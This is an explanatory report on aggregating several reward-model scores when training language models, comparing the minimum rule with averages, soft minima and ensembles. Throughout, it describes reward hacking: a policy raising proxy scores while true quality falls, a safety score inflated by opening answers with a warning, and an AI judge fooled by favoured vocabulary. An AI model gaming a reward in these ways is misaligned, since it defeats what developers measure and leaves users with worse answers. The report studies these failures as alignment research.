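# Worst-case aggregation of rewards and the least reliable reward model

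## How several reward scores become one training target

Worst-case aggregation is a way of training an AI system on several reward scores in which only the lowest score for each response counts. For example, developers who want an assistant to give correct, courteous and safe answers might build three reward models, one for each quality. A reward model is a learned model that scores responses in place of a human judge. The training algorithm needs a single number per response, so the developers must choose an aggregation rule, a function that turns the three scores into one. Averaging would let a high score for courtesy make up for a low score for safety. Taking the lowest score prevents this and focuses training on whichever quality is furthest behind.

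The three reward models will rarely be equally good. Suppose the correctness model learned from several hundred thousand human comparisons, the tone model learned from a few thousand comparisons by people who often disagreed, and the safety model gives a high score to any response that opens with a warning. Now a response scores 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for tone and 0.3 for safety. Under the minimum rule, also known as maximin, only the safety score affects training. That is sensible if the 0.3 is accurate. But the lowest score may tend to come from the least reliable reward model, in which case the minimum rule would base training on that model.

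### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the usual training objective from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which gives every response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

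$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the formula gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead raises that to about 95%. To learn these scores, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then train the whole model to score the responses people chose above the ones they rejected. The loss for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the formula gives to the labeler's choice.

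Reward scores are rough measures of human preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 70%.

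The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score a reward model gives leaves its fit to the data unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point, which has to be set by convention. OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstration answers averaged zero. The choice hardly matters with one reward model, but it can matter a great deal with three, because an offset (a constant added to all of one model's scores) can decide which of the three gives the lowest score.

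### How training uses the score

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-n sampling, involves no retraining. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, works in rounds. In each round, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. The advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. PPO makes the words of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit the change in each round, PPO sets a word's gradient to zero once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set ratio.

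*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the paper), and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average cancels any constant offset in a single reward model's scores. But if developers take the minimum across reward models before normalizing, this subtraction can't correct the result, because the offset has already affected which model's score was selected.

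Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the starting model. InstructGPT's training subtracted it from the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{response})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to the response, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. GRPO puts a similar term in the loss instead. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert writes that most training on human preferences uses the penalty, while many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers have switched it off.

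The same KL divergence is also used to measure how strongly a policy has been optimized. For best-of-n, it is conventionally calculated as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

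### Reward hacking and the overoptimization curve

Training has no access to the true reward, which is the quality the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to study it systematically in language models. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then optimized against each smaller model, the proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

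The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and came down. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. This $\beta$ is a fitted number, unrelated to the size of the KL penalty. Under best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

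The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the score reached at any given KL divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings, and later work with ensembles found the penalty more useful.

What the 2022 study left vague was the dependence on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply it. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

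$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The proof covers an idealized case with normally distributed rewards. Experiments then tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Across 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of $\log M$ accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula changed about a third of them, and the square root of $\log M$ then accounted for around 95 or 96% of the variation. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, so the law still has to be tested when the language model's own weights change.

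Under this law, more data helps only slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The amount of optimization that a reward model can support grows with the logarithm of its training data, so the correctness model, which has more data, can support more than the tone model. But all three reward models train the same assistant, which has a single KL distance from its starting point. A KL budget that suits the correctness model may therefore take training well past what the tone model can support.

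### Four aggregation rules

Write $r_1, \dots, r_m$ for the scores that one response receives from $m$ reward models. The commonest rule is the weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m$$

A gain of one point on objective $i$ is worth $w_i$ whether that objective stands high or low. The minimum rule is the opposite extreme:

$$R_{\min} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_m)$$

Between them lie the concave rules, under which a gain counts for more when the score is low. One is the soft minimum, with a temperature $\tau > 0$:

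$$R_{\text{soft}} = -\tau \log\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-r_i / \tau} \right)$$

As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero this approaches the minimum, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the plain average. Another is the power mean, for positive scores:

$$R_p = \left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean of the reward scores is their average at $p = 1$ and their harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and it approaches their minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity.

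For the response with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.57, the harmonic mean is 0.48, the soft minimum at $\tau = 0.1$ is 0.40, the power mean at $p = -4$ is 0.39, and the minimum is 0.30. The derivatives of these formulas matter more for training than the values, because they determine each objective's pressure share, the fraction of the aggregate's sensitivity that comes from that objective.

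Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so developers have to map them onto a positive scale before taking a power mean. The result depends on where zero falls on that scale, because adding the same constant to all three scores changes their relative weights in the power mean. The minimum and the soft minimum would only shift by that constant.

### One quality or several

When several reward models are all meant to measure the same thing, they form a reward-model ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. It compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

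Disagreement in an ensemble is a sign of error, because all five scores estimate how good the response is, and that has one right answer. The scores may scatter around that answer or share a bias, and the lowest is a cautious guess. Coste and colleagues argue for using the minimum because the combined score won't overrate a response if at least one member doesn't. They found that the minimum did reduce overoptimization.

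Taking the minimum serves a different purpose when the scores measure different qualities, such as correctness, tone and safety, than when an ensemble of models scores the same quality. A response can be correct and rude, so a high score beside a low one is no evidence that either is wrong. The minimum then gives priority to improving the weakest quality, rather than providing a cautious estimate of one quality. It also loses its protection against a single model's errors. If the safety model overrates a dangerous answer, an accurate tone model can't correct the mistake because it doesn't measure safety. Evidence about ensembles therefore applies only partly to the assistant. A developer can use both approaches, with an ensemble for each quality and a second rule for combining scores across qualities.

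### Each response or the average

"The minimum" is also ambiguous because it can be taken before or after averaging over responses. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each response separately. The alternative is to average each reward model's scores over many responses, then train to raise the lowest average.

Suppose the assistant writes two answers, one scoring 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for safety, and the other scoring 0.1 and 0.9. If we take the lower score for each answer and then average, the result is 0.1. If we first average each type of score across the answers and then take the minimum, the result is 0.5. The average of the minimums can never exceed the minimum of the averages. To do well under the first method, an assistant has to score well on every criterion in every answer, while under the second it can make up for a low score in one answer with a high score on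 the same criterion in another.

The two versions also differ in how measurement error affects them. When the minimum is taken for each response, the errors are not averaged down first, and the lowest-scoring reward model may change from one response to the next. When the minimum is taken over average scores, averaging over 1,000 responses shrinks independent errors about thirtyfold. Averaging does not reduce a constant offset in a reward model's scores, so an offset can determine which objective training prioritizes for a long stretch.

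### Three ways to be unreliable

"Worst measured" could mean at least three things. Random noise is error without any pattern across responses. (A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so the noise lies between responses, not between repeated readings.) Gao and colleagues worked out what such noise does on its own. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

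$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances that is half a point. Training wastes half its effort, but the true reward still goes up. Noise of this kind cannot produce the downward half of the overoptimization curve.

A constant offset does even less harm to a reward model used alone. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the case of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n sampling does as well as it would with the true reward. An offset becomes a problem only when a rule compares scores across reward models, as the minimum rule does.

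A reward model is exploitable when some bad responses score high and training can find them. Gao and colleagues blame the falling half of their curve mainly on this. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Wahi reports that, in a production system, an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for well-argued rationales from 23% to 80%. The gain was not real, because the new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly and the system's precision at finding defects had not changed. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues charted is one of several possible shapes. Wahi cites work in which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, depending on the conditions.

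A reward model can have one of these faults without the others. In the example, the tone model is the noisy one, the safety model is the exploitable one, and any of the three could have an offset. Developers who ask which model is least reliable therefore have to specify which fault they mean.

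## The argument that the minimum favours the worst-measured objective

Under the minimum rule, the further a score lies below the others, the more of the training pressure it receives. The case against the rule combines this mathematical fact with the claim that a faulty reward model is more likely than a sound one to give the lowest score.

### How much pressure the lowest score receives

To find an objective's pressure share, we divide the derivative of the aggregate with respect to its score by the sum of the derivatives for all the objectives. For the soft minimum, the derivative is

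$$\frac{\partial R_{\text{soft}}}{\partial r_i} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

These derivatives already add up to one, so they are the shares. For the power mean, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial R_p}{\partial r_i} = \frac{1}{m}\, R_p^{\,1-p}\, r_i^{\,p-1}$$

*One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) derives the same expression for a power mean of the probability ratios of the words in a response. The factor in front of $r_i^{\,p-1}$ is the same for every objective and cancels when we divide to get the shares, so each share is proportional to $r_i^{\,p-1}$.

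Take a response that scores 0.8 on two objectives and 0.4 on a third. Under the power mean, the third objective's derivative is $2^{1-p}$ times that of either of the others, which gives these shares:

| Aggregation rule | Share of the objective at 0.4 | Share of each objective at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average ($p = 1$) | 33% | 33% |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 50% | 25% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 67% | 17% |
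| Power mean with $p = -4$ | 94% | 3% |
| Minimum | 100% | 0% |

At $p = -4$, a small gain on the third objective counts 32 times as much as an equal gain on the first, and the third objective has 94% of the total weight. The soft minimum with $\tau = 0.1$ gives it a similar share, 96%. Adding 1 to all three scores leaves the soft minimum's share unchanged but cuts the share at $p = -4$ to 64%.

The formulas use only the scores, so a safety score of 0.4 produces the same 94% whether the answer is dangerous or the safety model has made an error.

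Concentrating pressure on low scores can work well. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to modify drug molecules, where each change has to improve some properties without spoiling others. Training one model on the plain average of the property scores lowered its success rate from 34% to 24%, while training it on the geometric mean instead raised the rate to 40%. The rate reached 49% when the team also put the properties on a common scale, on which a property due for improvement scored 0.5 at its target. However, the same software supplied the training rewards and graded the final molecules, so if the model had learned to exploit the software's errors, the experiment would have counted that as success.

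### Why pressure is not the same as movement

How far a score actually moves depends also on how easily training can raise it. Let $s_i$ be an objective's pressure share and $g_i$ the steepness with which its average score rises as training changes the language model's weights. If work on one objective has no effect on the others, a small training step raises each score by an amount proportional to

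$$s_i \, g_i^2$$

If the objective at 0.4 has 94% of the pressure but a slope only a tenth as steep as those of the other two, each of the others rises about three times as fast on 3% of the pressure. Under the exact minimum, the other two get none of the pressure, so they rise only if optimizing the objective at 0.4 also raises them.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a weighted sum with fixed weights steers training towards the rewards that are easier to raise or that give a signal more often, even when every reward is valid. The minimum rule has the opposite bias, because it keeps the pressure on a score that will not rise, whatever the reason.

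Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, observed pressure concentrating on one task and failing to move its reward. They trained language models on several kinds of reasoning problem at once and adjusted the weights to favour the kind with the lowest average reward. When they optimised strictly for the worst task, its weight rose quickly to nearly one and stayed there until another task became the worst. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that the models found easy, received almost no weight after the first few steps. The rewards came from problems with checkable answers, so these results are evidence about concentration, not faulty measurement.

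Ramesh and colleagues found that giving a task a large weight can have little effect. If all the answers in a GRPO group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. A task that the model always fails therefore gets the most weight, because its score is lowest, but adds nothing to training. The GRPO loss also doesn't reliably identify the worst task, because it can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. Ramesh and colleagues therefore based the weights on the rewards, and chose questions so that each task's share of those contributing to the update matched its weight.

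The argument against the minimum mainly concerns reward models that barely respond to real improvement. Such a model's score stays low however good the responses become, so the minimum rule keeps training on it. But a score may also rise slowly because the task is hard, and in that case the developers may want training to keep focusing on it.

### Random noise

Suppose five objectives are equally good on every response. Four reward models measure them exactly, and the fifth adds noise that is as likely to be negative as positive. If all five models were exact, they would always tie, and with ties broken at random each would be the lowest on a fifth of the responses. With the noise, the fifth model gives the lowest score whenever its error is negative, which is half the time, and the four exact models tie for the lowest score otherwise. The noisy model therefore receives 50% of the pressure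 and each exact model 12.5%. The size of the noise doesn't matter here, since even an error of 0.001 breaks the tie.

The size of the noise affects how much harm it does. In this example, the minimum equals the true score plus the fifth model's error whenever that error is negative, and equals the true score otherwise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the error that remains in the minimum has about 34% of the variance of the full noise. The plain average includes only a fifth of each error, which leaves 4% of the variance. When the noise and the true score have equal variance, a straight-line fit predicts about 0.75 points of true quality for each extra point of the minimum, compared with 0.96 for the average and 0.5 for the noisy model alone. The minimum therefore loses more of the training signal than the average does, but a higher minimum still predicts higher true quality.

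The argument is also strongest when all the objectives have equal true scores, but in practice a response may be strong on one quality and weak on another. If the five true scores vary independently around the same average, and the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, the noisy model gives the lowest score on about 26% of responses. This rises to 33% if the noise is twice as large, and approaches one half only as the noise becomes much larger than the differences between objectives. If the noisily measured objective has a true score well above the others, noise will seldom make it the lowest. With a lead of 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this happens on about one response in 700.

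If we average each model's scores over 1,000 responses before taking the minimum, a true gap of even 0.01 almost always decides which objective is lowest, despite noise of this size. In an exact tie, the noisy model would still score lowest half the time, but only by a tiny margin, and a little training on its objective would make another objective the lowest.

Noise that varies between responses could therefore give the wrong objective the lowest score on many responses, but it can't keep one objective at the bottom of a table of averages. Measurement error would do that only if it lowered the objective's scores on average. Bad labels might have this effect, much as they can raise a group's loss in Group DRO, a classification method that trains hardest on the group with the highest loss.

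### Offsets and the choice of zero

An offset in a reward model's scores does not average out. Suppose five objectives all have a true quality of 0.7, but the fifth model scores everything 0.2 too low. The fifth objective's score is then 0.5, and the minimum rule counts only that objective until its true quality reaches 0.9. If the best attainable quality is 0.85, the fifth objective has the lowest score throughout training. The other four can decline without affecting the aggregate, as long as their scores stay above the fifth's. In general, a downward offset of size $b$ lets the other objectives fall as much as $b$ below the true quality of the mismeasured one without lowering the aggregate.

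Milder rules reduce the effect. If four objectives score 0.7 and the fifth scores 0.5, the fifth's share is 65% under the soft minimum with $\tau = 0.1$ and 57% under the power mean with $p = -4$. Under the plain average it is 20%, and the offset makes no difference to training.

An upward offset does the reverse. If the assistant's safety model scored everything 0.4 too high, a response that deserved 0.3 for safety would get 0.7. Tone, at 0.6, would then be the lowest, and safety would receive no pressure despite having both the worst measurement and the worst performance. The direction of the offset therefore determines whether the minimum favors the mismeasured objective. When upward and downward offsets are equally likely and the objectives are otherwise equal, the offset acts like a single draw of noise that lasts for the whole training run. The mismeasured objective gets half the pressure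 on average across many projects, but either all or none of it in any one project.

People working on AI safety raised this problem well before developers routinely trained language models on human preferences. In April 2015, a contributor to an alignment forum proposed that a cautious AI maximize the lowest of several utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome, to limit the harm from not knowing which function was right. A commenter objected that if one function had an offset that put it well below the others, the AI would devote its attention and resources to that function at the expense of the rest. The commenter suggested a rule that would be closer to linear at first and approach the minimum as the AI's resources grew. Another participant wondered whether a soft minimum would help.

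According to one reply, the proposal already partly addressed this argument by setting every utility function to zero at the status quo, meaning the outcome expected if the AI simply shut down. No function could then start below the rest. However, according to the same reply, one function might still be much harder than the others to raise above zero, and more resources would then go to it.

Developers could do something similar with reward models by subtracting the starting model's average score on each objective. This removes constant offsets but changes the meaning of "lowest". An assistant that is courteous but unsafe before training starts with an average score of zero on both qualities, and the minimum then selects the objective that has improved least, even if the assistant was already excellent on it.

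Changing the zero does not remove another kind of measurement error, which supports the critics. Suppose improvements in correctness and tone are equally clear, so that a careful judge would prefer the better response 90% of the time in each case. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gap of 2.2 points. But if a third of the tone labels are flipped at random, the better response wins only 63% of the recorded comparisons, and a model fitted to them will learn a gap of about 0.55. Measured from a common zero, tone then appears to have gained only a quarter as much as correctness, so the minimum rule would keep training on tone until its real improvement was about four times that of correctness. In this example, noisy labels directly lower the score, and neither averaging over responses nor subtracting a baseline corrects it.

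Normalizing each objective's scores within a group of responses, as GRPO does with a single reward, corrects for differences in both offset and scale. One version of the *C-MORAL* method normalizes each property this way before applying a soft minimum. After normalization, however, a molecule's lowest score is for the property on which it does worst compared with others in its group, rather than the property furthest from its target. If most of the variation in a property's scores is noise, dividing by the standard deviation also gives that noise as much influence as real variation in the other properties.

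### Scores that training can inflate

The argument applies to an exploitable reward model only while its score is the lowest, so gaming that score can raise the minimum by no more than the distance to the next lowest score. In the earlier example, the response scores 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for tone and 0.3 for safety. If opening with a warning raises the safety score to 0.6 without making the answer any safer, the minimum rises by 0.3. Inflating the safety score further does not increase the minimum, because tone is then the lowest score.

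The average has no such cap. As the safety score goes from 0.3 to 0.6, the average rises by only 0.1, a third as much as the minimum, but it keeps rising after that. If the safety model gives raw Bradley-Terry scores with no upper limit, and the trick can push its score to 5, the average rises by about 1.6 in total. The minimum therefore gives a stronger incentive than the average to start gaming a low score, but no incentive to continue once that score has passed the next-lowest one.

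The cap can rise during training, so the inflated score can keep rising as the accurate ones do. If the assistant later improves its tone score to 0.7, the inflated safety score of 0.6 is again the lowest, and inflating it by another 0.1 raises the reward.

True safety, meanwhile, may stay the same or get worse. Once the warning has raised the measured score to 0.6, the minimum rule no longer puts pressure on safety alone, even though the answer is no safer. If an exploitable score starts high, the rule puts no pressure on it to begin with. This fits the critics' argument poorly, because a reward model that scores too generously is the least likely to give the lowest score. The danger is that training moves on too early from an objective that still needs work, not that it stays too long on a badly measured one.

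### Armstrong's argument from trade-offs

A broader objection to the minimum applies even if no reward model is faulty. Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, compared two ways for an AI to act when it doesn't know which utility function is correct. It can maximize an average of the candidates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct, or maximize the lowest of them. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.

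In Armstrong's setup, the AI knows every variable that might matter but not which ones really do. Some candidates are valuable in a roughly linear way, some may be necessary for anything else to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds, and some would be disastrous if they went below zero. A guess $\sigma$ picks out variables of each type, and its utility function is

$$U_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{a \in \sigma_1} a\Big) \prod_{b \in \sigma_2} H(b) \; - \sum_{c \in \sigma_3} e^{-c}$$

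where $H(b)$ is 1 if the necessary variable $b$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The weighted mixture averages $U_\sigma$ over all the guesses, and the conservative rule takes the lowest.

For the disastrous variables, the mixture and the minimum behave alike apart from a constant factor. For the linear variables, the minimum depends only on the lowest ones, although the setup says that they trade off one for one. The two methods differ most on the necessary variables. If $n$ out of $N$ candidates are truly necessary, letting one of them fall below zero loses a fraction $n/N$ of the linear value under the mixture, but loses everything under the minimum. In a case Armstrong imagines, only one candidate in a trillion trillion is necessary, yet the minimum treats them all as necessary.

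According to this argument, the loss has no limit. If one candidate variable is already below zero, the lowest $U_\sigma$ does not depend on the linear values, however large they are. An AI maximizing the minimum would then give up nearly all of the linear values for even the smallest chance of bringing that variable back above zero.

Something similar could happen to the assistant. Suppose its answers score 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for tone and 0 for safety, so that the minimum is 0. If a change left 999 answers in 1,000 scoring 0 on everything and the other scoring 0.1 on everything, the average minimum would rise to 0.0001, which is an improvement under the rule. Training would produce this result only if it found no better way to raise safety, and a KL penalty might well outweigh the gain. The loss is also limited when scores are bounded, because it is worth sacrificing another objective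 only until its score falls to the level of the lowest. But that level may be very low if it results from a large offset or an unresponsive reward model. In such cases Armstrong's objection and the objection about measurement reinforce each other.

Armstrong's complaint that the minimum throws away known trade-offs applies only if somebody knows them. Developers may not know how many points of courtesy are worth a point of safety, especially since the points come from separately trained reward models. But taking the minimum doesn't avoid the question, because comparing a 0.6 for tone with a 0.3 for safety already assumes that the two scales have the same zero and unit.

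Armstrong also argues, while calling the argument not fully proven, that developers can build any good reason for using a minimum into the weighted mixture instead. If the mixture has a problem that the minimum avoids, they can ask how bad it is and add a suitable penalty.

This is true only if the functions in the mixture can be nonlinear. Suppose the assistant can give one of three answers, which score 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.4 and 0.4 on two objectives. The minimum selects the third answer. A weighted average of the two scores never does, because one of the first two answers always averages at least 0.5. Armstrong's mixture can select the third because its component functions may include steep penalties for a low score, or even a minimum. The choice is then more about how steep the penalties should be and what they should apply to than about whether to use the minimum or a mixture.

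A mixture can also account for doubts about a reward model. In the example with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the developers might think there is an even chance that the third model scores 0.4 too low. If its score is correct, the third objective is the lowest and gets all the pressure. If its score is too low, all three objectives are equal and each gets a third, with ties split evenly. Averaging the minimums from these two cases gives the third objective 67% of the pressure instead of 100%, and the other two about 17% each instead of none.

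The example works because the developers thought of the offset and gave it a reasonable probability. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), an essay responding to Armstrong's earlier work, questions whether a mixture offers much protection otherwise. It points out that a weight sets the rate at which one function trades against the others and doesn't guarantee any function a share of the resources. If the correct utility function has less than half the weight, an outcome that is terrible by that function but excellent by all the others can score highest. The usual guarantees for such mixtures also assume that the correct function is among the candidates.

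In a reply to the essay, Armstrong agreed that the mixture has to include the correct function, but said the one-half threshold applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key variable sharply reduces utility, the mixture will protect that variable even when the function that values it has a small weight. The essay's author accepted that some further assumption was necessary but was reluctant to make it about resources. An alternative was to assume that candidates learned from the same data would tend to agree, but the author doubted that this would be enough.

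Armstrong also acknowledged that neither the mixture nor the minimum helps if every candidate omits an important variable. He allowed that the minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down what they value and how they would trade those things off.

A commenter on the 2021 post gave a case in which worst-case reasoning is correct even by Armstrong's standards. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of mines. If the driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows that the opponent placed them to do the most damage, the driver should plan for the worst distribution of mines, possibly by choosing a route at random. Errors in reward models become somewhat like those mines under strong optimization, because training searches for responses that score too high. The equivalent for the assistant would be to plan for the worst plausible errors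 in each reward model, but the lowest of three scores for different qualities contains no estimate of those errors.

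## The argument that the minimum guards against overrated responses

Researchers who have used the minimum rule with ensembles mostly worried about scores that are too high, because those cause the harm under optimization. If a response deserves 0.2 but scores 0.9, best-of-n sampling will return it and reinforcement learning will make it more likely. The rule's critics worry about scores that are too low, but these only cause the system to miss good answers.

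In an ensemble, the minimum's guarantee against overrating can be stated exactly. Write $R(y)$ for the true reward of a response $y$ and $r_1(y), \dots, r_k(y)$ for the models' scores. If at least one model does not overrate $y$, then

$$\min_i r_i(y) \le R(y)$$

The minimum is no higher than any of the scores, so it isn't too high as long as at least one score isn't. Coste and colleagues note that the average lacks this protection, because one model that overrates a response raises the average even if all the others are right.

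### Five outputs and two faulty proxies

Wahi gives an example, small enough to check by hand, in which two proxies score the five outputs a system can produce. Proxy A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare and poor. Proxy B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the system writes before any optimization. Wahi uses the proxies only separately, to compare ways of optimizing. The combined and shifted scores in the last three columns are this report's own calculations from Wahi's numbers.

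| Output | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Minimum | Average | B minus 0.9 | New minimum | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.025 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.375 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.21 |
| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

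With enough samples, best-of-n on proxy A returns e, which is worth 0.1, and best-of-n on proxy B returns a, which is worth 0. Both are worse than the system's average of 0.31 without optimization. Best-of-n on the minimum of the two proxies returns c, the best output. The two proxies never overrate the same output, so the guarantee applies to all five outputs, and the minimum also ranks them in the correct order.

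The average returns c as well, so the example as it stands gives little reason to prefer the minimum. The two rules choose different responses when the errors are larger. If proxy A had no upper limit and gave e a score above 1.55, the average would return e. The minimum would still score e at 0.10, however high A's score was.

### What an offset does to the guarantee

Subtracting 0.9 from every score that proxy B gives doesn't change how B ranks the outputs. But none of B's scores is now higher than A's, so the minimum equals B's score for every output and returns a, the worst of the five. The average drops by 0.45 for every output, so it still returns c.

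Strictly speaking, the guarantee survives the shift. The new minimum overrates nothing, and it underrates four of the outputs by 0.9 or more. A promise never to overrate is therefore not enough to find a good response. It also matters how far the minimum underrates the best one. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $\hat{y}$ the response with the highest minimum, and $u$ the amount by which the minimum underrates $y^*$. If the minimum overrates nothing, then

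$$R(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; \min_i r_i(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; \min_i r_i(y^*) \;=\; R(y^*) - u$$

Before the shift, $u$ is 0.1, so the selected output must be worth at least 0.8. After the shift, $u$ is 0.95 and the bound is −0.05, which even the worst output satisfies.

Any downward shift of more than 0.85 has the same effect. If B's scores instead rise by more than 0.4, the minimum returns d, and if they rise by more than 0.82, it returns e. The guarantee's condition fails in both of these cases because both proxies now overrate the outputs that only A overrated before. The minimum therefore finds the best output only if B's scores shift down by no more than 0.85 or up by no more than 0.4. That range is wide on a scale from 0 to 1, but raw Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so nothing keeps the zeros of two models that close.

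Wahi warns that the gap between a proxy and the true reward changes with the proxy's units and offset. "Overrated" has a clear meaning only when the scores and the true reward share a scale.

### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues made the early experimental case for the minimum, using models that are tiny by current standards. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

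Their variance penalty, which they compared with the mean and the minimum, charges for disagreement among the five reward models:

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. The name stands for uncertainty-weighted optimization.

The minimum also penalizes disagreement, though less obviously. If the errors of five models are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest score is on average $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. The variance penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for most of the published results, averages about $0.4\sigma^2$, which is smaller as long as $\sigma$ is below about 2.9 points. The variance penalty also handles the offset in the five-output example better. It still selects c after the shift at $\lambda = 0.5$,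 and $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 2.1 before it selected a.

Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) finished about 30% above the average single reward model when the labels were clean. With 25% label noise, the advantage grew to about 75%. The gold score under the mean then peaked and fell, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. But when Coste and colleagues compared the selected answers prompt by prompt, the three rules performed almost equally well. In the noisy case, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalty. Most of the benefit in best-of-n seems to have come from using five models rather than from how their scores were combined.

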